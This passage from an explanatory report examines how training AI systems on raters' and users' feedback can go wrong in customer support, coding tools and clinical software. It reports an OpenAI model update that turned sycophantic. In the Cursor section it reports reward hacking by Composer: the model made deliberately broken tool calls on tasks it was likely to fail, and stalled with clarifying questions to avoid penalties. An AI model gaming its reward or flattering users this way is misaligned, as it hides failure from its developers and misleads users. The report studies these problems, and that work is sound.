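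OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it's unclear from this case how much of the flattery came from user ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment. Still, the update shows that a major developer's training and testing can fail to remove a flaw associated with user approval before release. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt much of Wen and colleagues' evidence, accept that training on user feedback has caused such problems in deployed systems. They consider feedback from paid annotators a separate question.

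### The missing experiment on raters' incentives

None of these studies varied what human raters stood to gain. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had limited time. *RLHS* varied whether feedback reflected later events, and Hahm and colleagues varied whether a bias accompanied better answers. Williams and colleagues varied what their simulated users rewarded, but only by instructing a language model, so their results can't show how a person would respond to a bonus or target.

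A direct test would give groups of raters different incentives, train a separate model on each group's ratings and compare the models' behaviour. No published study appears to have done this.

Some studies come close to testing how raters' own interests affect the models trained on their ratings. Liu and colleagues studied raters' pay but not its effect on trained models. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on biased ratings, but the raters were simulated.

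Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, show that a developer who averages the ratings of strategic raters never learns which rater is most accurate, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of feedback rounds. Their method, which they tested in simulations, instead adjusts each rater's weight over time so that honesty is the best strategy. The total loss then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only about double it. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that the raters in this model try to influence the estimated reward, whereas real raters are more likely to care about how the finished system behaves.

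The travel company could run the missing experiment by giving a random half of its support workers a target for closing cases. Both groups would rate the same pairs of drafts under the same instructions. The company would train a copy of the same model on each group's ratings and test both copies on new cases.

Even a moderate effect on the ratings would be fairly easy to detect. If the target gave case-closing replies the same bonus of 0.5 as in the earlier examples, the company would need about 340 independent comparisons of otherwise equal drafts in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. In practice it would need more, because each worker's choices tend to be similar.

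Training the models need not be very expensive either. Each of Chandna and colleagues' long-context runs took eight high-end processors about three days, which was difficult to afford on their academic budget but would be manageable for a large company. Measuring the effect on customers would be harder, because ratings from either group of workers could reproduce the bias the company was trying to measure. The company would instead have to send each model's replies to randomly chosen customers and track what happened to those customers.

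## Deployed workplace assistants and coding tools

Some companies already train AI systems on what people do with them at work, and a few have published their methods. None of these companies varied what the raters stood to gain, so an experiment that tests the effect of those incentives is still missing. The published accounts do show what each company records, what it rewards, and whether it checks what happened to the people the system should serve.

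The table compares four systems. Airbnb's system drafts replies for support workers, NVIDIA's NVInfo answers employees' questions about the company, and Cursor's Composer writes code. The fourth is an assistant that three economists studied in a large software firm's customer support operation.

| System | Who rates | What the company records | What training rewards | Outcome measured for the beneficiary |
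|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's drafting tool | Support workers | Preferences, use of drafts, judgments of sources | Drafts that workers prefer and use | None for customers |
| NVInfo | Employees who asked the question | Thumbs up or down, with comments | Correct handling of the question | Accuracy on test questions |
| Composer | Software developers | What they do after each reply | Signs that they are satisfied | None for employers or the software's users |
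| Support assistant at a software firm | Nobody rates drafts directly | Past conversations and how they ended | Patterns that go with solved problems and short conversations | Problems solved, customer satisfaction |

### Airbnb: preferring a draft and sending it

Airbnb's pilot involved 40 support workers in the United States and more than 5,000 cases. Each worker annotated about 11 cases a day on top of normal duties, in a messaging channel where the company had hours to reply. Zhao and colleagues asked them for four things in each case:

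- which of two drafts was better, and whether it was slightly, clearly or significantly better
- whether they would use the draft, and why
- whether the documents behind the draft were relevant
- which documents they needed that the system had missed.

A human expert and a language model then checked these answers for contradictions with what the worker wrote to the customer. For example, a worker might prefer draft A but send draft B, or reject a draft for its formatting and then use the same formatting. Preferences passed this check 83 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent under the older process, in which people labelled past conversations in spreadsheets.

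Like showing raters the same pair twice, this check catches carelessness but not a steady preference for replies that close the case.

Zhao and colleagues also compared versions of the system trained on different parts of the workers' feedback. They trained one on drafts that workers had called clearly or significantly better, and another only on those that the worker had also adopted.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
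|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Strongly preferred drafts | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Strongly preferred drafts that workers also adopted | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Helpfulness here is an estimate of how likely the company's experts, such as support workers, are to prefer a reply. It combines a model trained on such preferences with GPT-4's answers to seven prompts. Citation correctness is the number of documents that both the system and a person chose, divided by the number that either chose. If the system cites two documents and the person picked three, with one in common, the score is 0.25.

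Training on strong preferences alone produced replies that workers would like better but that had worse sources. Requiring adoption cut the gain in helpfulness by two-thirds but raised citation correctness above its starting level.

One likely reason is that a comparison records which draft is better even if the worker would send neither. Another is that a worker may choose between drafts by how they read, and check the policy only before sending one to a customer. The adoption rule also left less data to train on, which could explain the smaller gain in helpfulness but not the improvement in citations. Zhao and colleagues didn't test these explanations or report margins of error for the scores.

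The measured gap is between two signals from the same workers, and neither score involves a customer. The helpfulness score predicts workers' preferences, so training on those preferences would be expected to raise it. Adoption can also reflect workers' incentives. A worker with a target for closing cases would adopt drafts that close them, so the rule that improved the citations could strengthen the bias toward closing cases.

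In the main comparison, people preferred the retrained system's replies 60 percent of the time and the old system's 33 percent. Workers also adopted its drafts 4.5 percent more often. The share of replies that were factually correct and followed policy rose from 85.1 to 88.2 percent. This last figure is the closest measure of the customer's interests, because a wrong statement about a refund can hurt a customer even if the worker likes the draft. But support workers judged correctness too. Customer satisfaction and time to resolution appear only in the plans for future work, so the pilot can't show whether customers were better off.

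A smaller experiment, on about 2,000 cases, compared workers who annotated during the conversation with workers who annotated afterwards. Human reviewers found the two groups' preferences about equally consistent, at 72.3 and 72.8 percent. Delay worsened only the reports of missing documents, whose combined human and AI score fell from 76.5 to 63.9 percent. Having a customer waiting therefore doesn't seem to have made preferences less consistent, though the test would not detect a bias that both groups shared. The result also suggests that ratings collected after the outcome is known, as in *RLHS*, need not be less consistent.

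Zhao and colleagues don't describe how Airbnb paid or assessed the 40 workers. A target for closing cases could plausibly bias a system like this one, but nobody has shown that such a target affected Airbnb's system.

### NVInfo: what a few volunteers can show

The employees who rate NVInfo's answers are also the people it serves. An employee who asks how much holiday she is due has no obvious reason to approve a wrong answer. But most employees don't rate the answers they get, which makes the ratings less useful.

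Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, report that NVInfo is open to more than 30,000 employees, about 800 of whom use it in a given week. Over three months, users gave it 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down. They ask about 2,000 questions a week, so they rated roughly one answer in 20. Users who gave no rating may have been satisfied, given up, or not noticed that the answer was wrong. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and think dissatisfied users are more likely to respond.

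Feedback from a few volunteers can still reveal that a fault exists. For example, a single complaint is enough to expose the mistake the system made when an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA's Canadian staff get. It sent the question to the component that handles public holidays instead of the one for company policies.

Volunteers are much less useful for estimating how common a fault is. Of the 495 complaints, 26 (5.25 percent) involved a question sent to the wrong component. This figure is accurate to about two percentage points as a share of complaints, but we don't know how accurate it is as a share of all bad answers, because people may complain about some kinds of failure more than others. More than 90 percent of the complaints had causes other than the two the engineers set out to fix.

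The engineers also had little feedback to work with. They trained a smaller model to direct questions using 729 examples and 32 corrected mistakes. There were also 729 thumbs-up, so the engineers seem to have treated a user's approval as evidence that the question had gone to the right place, which the user can't see. The new model directed 96 percent of test questions correctly, the same as a model almost nine times its size.

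The second fault arose when the system reworded questions before searching for an answer. The engineers read 250 complaints, found ten clear cases of this fault, and had a language model generate 5,000 training examples based on four of them. The retrained model scored 77.5 percent on a portion of those examples, up from 73.8 percent. The gain was measured on variations of four complaints, so it doesn't show that employees got better answers overall.

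Nothing suggests that the people who made those four complaints had a private interest in the result. But the method gave them far more influence than ordinary users had, and it would have given the same influence to someone with such an interest.

### Cursor: developers' behaviour as reward

Cursor has far more data, because it learns from behaviour that developers produce anyway. Its autocomplete model, Tab, is the simpler case. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the developer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If she would accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

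0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Developers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. This is more convenient for them, but the figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any good.

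Composer makes larger changes, so Cursor bases its rewards on what the developer does next. Jackson and colleagues report three changes from tests on live users of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| Developer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

They don't give the underlying rates or margins of error. The first two measures describe developers' reactions, which are what the training rewards, so they show that the method improved what it was trained to improve. None of the three covers security or how easily someone else could maintain the code.

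Composer also found two ways to avoid penalties, one of which involved broken tool calls. The model uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which it had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the developer clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

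Neither case is an example of raters' interests differing from those of the people the model should serve. The model would have exploited how Cursor recorded and scored developers' responses even if those responses had been completely honest. But both cases show how quickly a model can learn to exploit a fault in the reward, whatever its source.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of this kind of cheating, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated test gets a higher score, while people with work to finish are less likely to tolerate it. Jackson and colleagues reason that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better, and that each attempt to cheat alerts developers to a flaw.

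This argument is persuasive for faults that get in a developer's way, because she will notice if the program crashes or the assistant ignores her request. However, the engineers credit their own monitoring with catching the problem with the clarifying questions. Composer also usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A missing security check may cause no trouble in that hour, or at any time while the developer who accepted the edit still works on the project.

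A developer's employer may care more than she does about checking code carefully before accepting it. If she has a deadline on Friday, accepting code that seems to work helps her meet it, but a colleague may have to repair it next year. Someone who maintains her own project has more reason to look closely because she will do more of the later repairs herself. The gap in interests therefore depends on the developer's situation, and Cursor's published figures don't separate these two groups.

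User behaviour is one of several influences on Composer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes training a later version in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. Cursor also rewards coding style separately and tests code quality. These measures could offset a preference for convenient code, but Cursor has not reported how much they do.

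There is better evidence that developers' reactions contain useful information. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) collected conversations between senior software engineers at its own company and a coding assistant. A language model classed 20 percent of the engineers' follow-up messages as disapproving and only 3.5 percent as approving, since satisfied engineers usually just moved on to the next request.

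The team then trained one model to imitate all the assistant's work in these conversations. A second model also learned to favour the parts that engineers had approved of and avoid those they had not. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs, the first model solved 54.2 percent of tasks and the second 59.8 percent. Automated tests score the solutions, so the engineers' approval plays no part in the scoring. The tests do not check whether the code is secure or easy to maintain, where a developer's interests are more likely to differ from her employer's.

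The labelling model also recorded whether each engineer's judgment was fair. If an engineer rejected a result even though the assistant had followed its instructions, the model gave a negative label but marked the judgment as unreasonable. Few systems distinguish between what a rater expressed and what the rater should have expressed. But the approach can only assess what engineers mention, so it misses flaws that nobody notices.

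### Whether accepted code is good code

Open-source projects let researchers check how well acceptance indicates quality. A developer or AI agent proposes a change, called a pull request, and someone on the project decides whether to merge it. Researchers can then inspect the merged code and follow what happens to it.

Acceptance often fails to screen out flawed code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examines changes AI agents made to tidy code without altering what it does. Projects merged 73.5 percent of them. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from a code checker, often while removing old ones, and projects merged some with security warnings without any visible discussion of the risk. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examines pull requests involving the files that tell a computer how to assemble a program. Projects merged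 238 of 387, most of them as soon as automated checks had passed and with no changes by a human reviewer.

Rejection can be as poor a guide to code quality as acceptance. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) examined 675 such requests and found that projects merged many flawed ones, while rejections often came from inactivity or missing tests. A system trained to avoid rejected code would partly learn to avoid code that people had forgotten about rather than code they had judged to be bad.

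Human programmers also write flawed code that gets merged, so these findings don't show that AI code is worse. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no type of vulnerability that was more common in agents' pull requests than in people's. Passwords and other credentials written directly into the code appeared in 0.9 percent of agents' requests, compared with 2.2 percent of people's. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI and human code were similar in structure and that their security differences depended on the programming language.

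The result most directly relevant to Cursor's reward comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which uses a dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions. It recorded how much of an agent's code developers kept, and used a security scanner to check the code before and after each change.

| Who wrote the final code | Share of the agent's code that developers kept | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
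|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Not applicable | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent | 62.6% | 0.15 |
| Agent wrote at least 99% | 69.9% | 0.47 |

Developers kept the largest share of the agent's code in the sessions that added the most security warnings. If a company rewarded a model for code that developers keep, these sessions would on average earn higher rewards.

The comparison doesn't prove that developers overlooked the problems. The projects where people let an agent write everything may differ from their other projects, and a scanner's warning is not a confirmed vulnerability. The developers had also chosen to share their sessions, so they may not be typical. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Developers objected to the agent's work after nearly half of their prompts, whoever wrote the final code, so they were not simply passive.

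Code that looks fine when a project accepts it can also cause work later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects for about a year. Later changes altered or removed AI-written and human-written lines at about the same overall rate, but bug fixes were 46 percent more frequent for the AI-written lines. The maintenance burden of AI code tended to be about 6 percent higher for every additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. This fits the idea that approval means little if nobody reads the code, although projects that skip reviews may have other weaknesses.

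The 46 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied Xia and Miller's design to different projects. They again found no significant overall difference, but the result for corrections depended on how they classified the reason for each change. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgments of those reasons, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

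Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their analysis of how long code lasts, varying choices such as whether a renamed variable counts as a modification. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, whether its code outlasted human code depended on the method. Cursor's 2.28 percent rise in persistent edits may also depend on how the company defines persistence. Whatever the definition, a line of code may last because it is good or because nobody has looked at it since it was written.

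How much of an AI's work people keep may still be a better training signal than whether they approve it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained models to predict whether a coding agent had succeeded. Models that learned from how much of the agent's code survived into the final merged version were better at telling successes from failures than models that learned only from whether the project merged the code. However, only 4 percent of the agent's work samples had a survival label. The measure also stops at the merge, so it misses faults found later.

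The delay matters because a coding tool's benefits can appear before its problems. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from code checkers rose by 30 percent and the code's complexity by 41 percent, and these increases lasted. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. But a reward that Cursor collects within an hour would reflect the early speed but not the later complexity.

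These studies measure a gap between what developers accept and how good the code is. They do not show that developers' incentives cause the gap, since a developer may miss a flaw she would have wanted to fix. Most of them also cover open-source projects, so the conflict between an employee and an employer remains plausible but unmeasured. The studies also do not show that training on acceptance makes code worse. Cursor could test that by running a security scanner on the code Composer writes for the same tasks before and after a period of live training.

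### Training on outcomes and top performers

A company can also train an AI on records of past work instead of workers' ratings of its output. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant that suggested replies for customer support workers to use. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, together with whether the worker solved the problem, how long this took and whether the worker was a top performer. From this data, the system could learn which ways of handling a customer tended to work well.

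A system that learns from top performers' conversations copies their behaviour more than other workers'. Learning from accepted suggestions would instead give more influence to the lowest-rated workers, who followed the AI about twice as often as the highest-rated workers in the Alibaba experiment.

Among the study's 5,172 workers, those with access to the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers both worked faster and did better work. Customers were less likely to ask for a manager, though their average satisfaction scores barely changed.

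These results come from comparing workers who had the assistant with workers who didn't. They cannot show that outcomes make better training data than ratings, because nobody trained a second assistant on the workers' ratings and tested it alongside the first.

Outcome data can also be biased. Conversation length measures speed, so a system that learns from it may favour brief replies even if no worker has a reason to. The travel company might count a case as solved once the customer has her refund, even if she has nowhere to sleep. The bias would then come from the firm's choice of measure, not from its raters.

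The method also depends on a continuing supply of good conversations. The most skilled workers in the study gained a little speed, but the quality of their work fell slightly. If they relied on suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves, later versions of the assistant would learn from poorer examples. They may also have a reason to hold back because the assistant passes their methods on to everyone else, as in Gans and Landry's model of workers who train their replacements.

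## Deployed clinical tools: alerts, message drafts, visit notes and coverage predictions

Doctors and nurses dismiss software's alerts, rewrite the messages it drafts and sign the visit notes it writes. Each response can become training data for tools that affect patients who never see that response. At least one hospital system has trained an AI daily on such responses. For message drafts, visit notes and coverage predictions, researchers and courts have learned more about clinicians' incentives and patients' experience than about how the tools are trained.

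### Alerts that doctors ignore

Clinicians ignore most of the warnings that electronic health records show them about risky prescriptions and overdue care. At NYU Langone Health in New York, the number of different alerts that could interrupt a clinician grew from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes one response, SmartCDS, which hides reminders about the shingles vaccine when a clinician seems unlikely to act on them.

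SmartCDS learned from records of how clinicians had handled earlier reminders. A visit was a positive example if the clinician responded to the reminder in any way, such as by ordering the vaccine, postponing the reminder or recording that the patient had refused, and a negative example if the clinician ignored it. The label therefore records whether the clinician responded, not whether the patient needed the vaccine. From January 2017 to March 2019, clinicians responded to the reminder at 16 percent of visits, and at 5 percent they responded by ordering the vaccine.

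Some clinicians never responded to reminders, while others responded up to 92 percent of the time, and the model relied most on each clinician's history. Every day, the system added the previous day's records to its training data, retrained the model and recalculated the cutoff score for the lower-ranked half of reminders. It then hid that half at the next day's scheduled appointments, except at patients' first primary care visits.

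This rule looked safe on past data because clinicians had ignored 99.77 percent of the reminders in the lower half. The hospital then tested the system for six weeks, turning it on every other week. The system hid 43.67 percent of the reminders that clinicians would otherwise have seen.

| Weekly average | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Reminders with a response | 1,162 | 1,118 |
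| Vaccine orders | 331.3 | 326.3 |

The small declines in responses and orders are not statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that hiding reminders didn't cause a large loss of vaccinations. But with only three weeks of each kind, the test could have missed a fall in orders of more than 10 percent.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how a clinician would have responded to a reminder she never saw. This complicates the daily retraining. If the system leaves hidden reminders out of its data, it has few chances to detect a change in a clinician's habits. If it counts them as ignored, its decision to hide a reminder becomes evidence that hiding it was right. The hospital could avoid both problems by showing a random 5% of the reminders the model would have hidden. Clinicians would see about 130 more reminders a week in total, and their responses would show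 how much the hospital was losing by hiding the rest.

A doctor who is running late saves a little time by ignoring a reminder, even if the patient would have wanted the vaccine. SmartCDS then shows her fewer reminders. Because it learns each clinician's habits, the harm falls mainly on her own patients, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues behaved badly mainly with the users who rewarded it for doing so. Two patients of the same age with the same vaccination record could get different reminders because of how their doctors had responded to reminders about other patients. But nobody measured why clinicians ignored the reminders. Some may have known that the patient had already refused, and the hospital would want the system to learn from that.

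Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, applied the same idea to prescriptions, where a missed warning can do more immediate harm. Using 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, they trained models to predict whether the physician would accept the alert. The inputs included the drug, the diagnosis and the physician's identity. Given one accepted and one rejected alert, the best model scored the accepted one higher about 94 percent of the time.

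Poly and colleagues suggest that hospitals withhold alerts that a physician would probably reject, or show them less prominently, and email the physician a weekly report about them. At the accuracy they report, this would withhold or make less prominent about 13 percent of the alerts that physicians would have accepted. They tested their prediction model only on past data.

Many rejected alerts, though not all, are useless, and hiding those matters little. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined the patients' records and judged only 28 of the alerts (7.3 percent) clinically appropriate. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, which means they went ahead with the prescription. The reviewers thought 340 of these overrides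 were right, so an override was usually sound feedback.

But doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts. Park and colleagues suggest that seeing so many irrelevant warnings had made overriding a habit. A system could still learn from these doctors, because they followed 46 percent of the appropriate alerts and at most 4 percent of the others. If a model could tell the two kinds apart, it would rank the appropriate alerts higher, and hiding the lower half would lose none of them. But hiding every alert that doctors were more likely to override than follow would remove the appropriate ones too.

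The model needs the right information to tell them apart. The reviewers in Seoul looked up laboratory results, such as measures of kidney function, which Poly and colleagues did not use as inputs. Suppose 100 alerts about one antibiotic include seven for patients whose kidneys can't cope with the dose. A doctor follows three of those seven and three of the other 93. A model without kidney results learns only that she accepts 6 percent of alerts about this drug, and may hide them all.

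The hospital's log of which alerts doctors followed was also unreliable. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as followed, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. A system trained on the log would have treated those alerts as successes.

The 7.3 percent doesn't apply to alerts in general, because Park and colleagues chose 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode. The reviewers agreed only modestly about whether doctors had responded appropriately, so expert labels would be noisy as well.

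The harm from a wrongly ignored alert depends on what happens to the patient, which Park and colleagues didn't measure for the 15 cases. Poly and colleagues write that ignoring relevant alerts harms patients and is associated with higher mortality, but their data contain no patient outcomes. Hiding all 382 alerts in Seoul would have spared doctors 354 irrelevant warnings and lost the 13 that worked. That would be better only if the benefit of one effective warning were smaller than the harm of about 27 irrelevant ones. This might be true for a drug with mild side effects, but hardly for one that can stop the heart.

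### Drafted replies to patients

Some hospitals now use a language model to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors. The clinician can edit the draft or start from a blank page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools. In three of the pilots it describes, clinicians used 12 to 20 percent of the drafts. In a later phase of one pilot, by Afshar and colleagues, use rose to about 36 percent after nurses joined. Even there, clinicians sent only 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing.

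In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed 919 messages from 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital that recorded what clinicians did with each AI draft. The clinicians started from the draft 58 percent of the time but often rewrote nearly all of it.

| How the clinician replied | Messages | Typical draft | Typical reply | Typical total time |
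|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 49 words | 34 words | 157 seconds |
| Started from the draft, little of it left | 302 | 50 words | 37 words | 171 seconds |
| Started from the draft and kept at least a tenth | 227 | 53 words | 54 words | 153 seconds |

Only about a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of the draft. Using a draft saved clinicians writing time, but they spent longer reading before they began to write.

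People who read AI replies from a patient's point of view tend to be more enthusiastic. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, compared AI replies with clinicians' replies to 59 real messages from patients at Stanford. The AI replies averaged about 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254. Thirty volunteers rated their satisfaction with the AI replies at 3.96 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.05 for the clinicians' replies. The volunteers had not written the original messages, and the AI replies they read came from the set-up that clinicians had rated best.

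Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found a smaller difference. They surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system about replies to three invented messages, and the AI replies scored 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale. But in a study by Reynolds and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues include in their review, both physicians and other readers mostly preferred physicians' replies about skin conditions to ChatGPT's.

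Length may explain part of the preference. In the Stanford study, the volunteers preferred clinicians' longer replies to their shorter ones, but length made no clear difference among the AI replies. Kim and colleagues suggest that extreme brevity puts patients off. But brevity saves clinicians effort, so clinicians and patients may want different things from a draft.

A company could train its drafting model on the Dutch clinicians' edits, using the three kinds of data that Misra and colleagues get from a correction. A model that imitated the final replies would learn to write messages of around 35 to 55 words. If it learned from pairs of drafts and final replies, with the final reply preferred, it would usually learn that shorter is better, because in three-quarters of the cases the clinician discarded all or most of the draft, and the typical reply was then 13 to 15 words shorter than the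 draft.

If the model instead learned to minimise editing, it would favour text that clinicians leave unchanged, including mistakes they don't notice. Hu and colleagues describe a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7 percent of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

But clinicians also edit drafts to add knowledge the model lacks, and a model should learn from those edits. At the Dutch hospital, for example, one patient asked about sending a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The doctor noticed which test the patient was going to have, advised waiting four weeks after the virus and explained what would happen if the result was high. She also sympathised with the patient and wished them well, and her reply was about twice as long as the draft.

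The company could try to tell whether a clinician's edits reflect her knowledge or her haste by comparing the edits she makes on quiet and busy days. If she removes explanations only when 40 messages are waiting, she is probably saving time rather than correcting the draft. The comparison would be imperfect, because busy days may also bring different kinds of questions.

Hu and colleagues describe CLAIR-Short, an open language model that researchers fine-tuned on 499,286 pairs of patient messages and clinicians' ordinary replies. Four primary care physicians rated its replies to ten representative messages well below those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also rated them below replies from CLAIR-Long, which was trained on the same data plus 5,000 patient questions answered by GPT-4. The physicians gave clinicians' real replies low ratings too.

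Physicians may have preferred the GPT models' replies partly because those models were more capable to begin with, and the test used only ten messages. Still, the result fits the idea that real replies reflect the time available to write them. The physicians who rated the replies belonged to the same profession as the people who wrote them, but they may have preferred fuller answers because they didn't have to write them while working through an inbox.

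It is unclear whether any vendor trains its models on clinicians' edits. Several hospitals have used clinicians' feedback to revise the prompts, the instructions the model receives with each message. In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians gave fewer thumbs-down ratings after such a revision, though they did not use more of the drafts. Revising prompts can make later drafts reflect clinicians' preferences without any training. The Dutch hospital did not change its prompts after its pilot began, so its clinicians' edits did not affect later drafts in this way.

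A hospital can also ask patients to judge the replies. In another study in the review, Yan and colleagues used both physicians and five patient advisers as judges. After the team revised the prompts, physicians accepted more drafts and the advisers reported better tone and quality, so the two groups' interests did not always conflict.

Patients' ratings also have weaknesses. In the Stanford study, the volunteers were most satisfied with the AI's replies about cardiology, while clinicians rated those about endocrinology highest for information and empathy. Duke's respondents were 0.13 points less satisfied when told that a computer had written the reply than when told a clinician had, regardless of who had written it. A company that trained only on patients' satisfaction could end up with pleasant replies that give worse advice.

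### Visit notes and billing

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, which the doctor checks and signs. In the United States, the note also has to justify the bill. Doctors bill ordinary office visits at several levels, and the more complex levels pay more. A note that records more of what happened can support a higher level, so doctors and their employers can earn more from it.

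Vendors advertise the effect of AI scribes on billing. *Policy brief*, an article on AI scribes and billing, quotes a 2025 announcement by Ambience Healthcare that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, the health economist Hannah Neprash notes that billing tools are now common in scribes, and that some vendors promise to maximise the number and severity of the diagnoses a doctor records.

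The best estimate of how billing changes when physicians adopt an AI scribe comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 1,565 physicians at the University of California San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. It compared how adopters' billing changed after they got the tool with how other physicians' billing changed over the same period. It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which US insurers use to set the price of a service.

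Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week and had 0.80 more visits, increases that UCSF puts at 5.8 and 2.8 percent. About half of the extra billing therefore seems to have come from seeing more patients, and the rest from billing more per visit. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra RVUs were worth about $3,044 a year for each physician.

Insurers did not reject a larger share of adopters' claims. This is evidence against crude overbilling, but weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, because insurers usually judge a bill by comparing it with the note. If the scribe's note overstates how complex the visit was, the two will still match.

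Holmgren and colleagues could not determine whether the extra billing per visit came from more care, more accurate billing or upcoding (billing for a more complex service than the patient received). Physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't in ways the researchers couldn't observe. But the two groups' billing had followed similar trends before adoption, so such differences are a less likely explanation.

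Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers a longer period but has no comparison group. It examines coding intensity, the share of visits that doctors bill at the more complex levels, at six large US health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, this share rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. At one system, doctors billed 80 percent of new patients' visits at the two highest levels in 2024, up from 60.5 percent.

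Much of this rise probably has other causes. The period began several years before most hospitals adopted scribes. In 2021, new national rules based billing levels less on the written history and examination and more on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the total time spent. Billing also rose in physicians' offices nationwide, where the share of established patients' visits billed at the second-highest level went from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45 percent in 2023.

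Trilliant Health also argues that doctors used to bill too little. A doctor who forgot to write down part of a visit, or feared being accused of fraud, could choose a lower level than the rules allowed. A scribe that records everything would then raise bills by making them more accurate. This is plausible, and it would mean that higher coding intensity is partly a correction.

Trilliant Health reasons that the increase would be fraudulent only if vendors or doctors at unrelated health systems had conspired. This is less convincing as an argument against exaggeration in general, because doctors who share an incentive can push a system in the same direction without agreeing to. If a vendor trained its scribe on notes that doctors signed without changes, and doctors everywhere were slower to correct an overstatement that raised the bill than one that lowered it, the scribe would learn to overstate,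 even if no doctor intended or noticed it.

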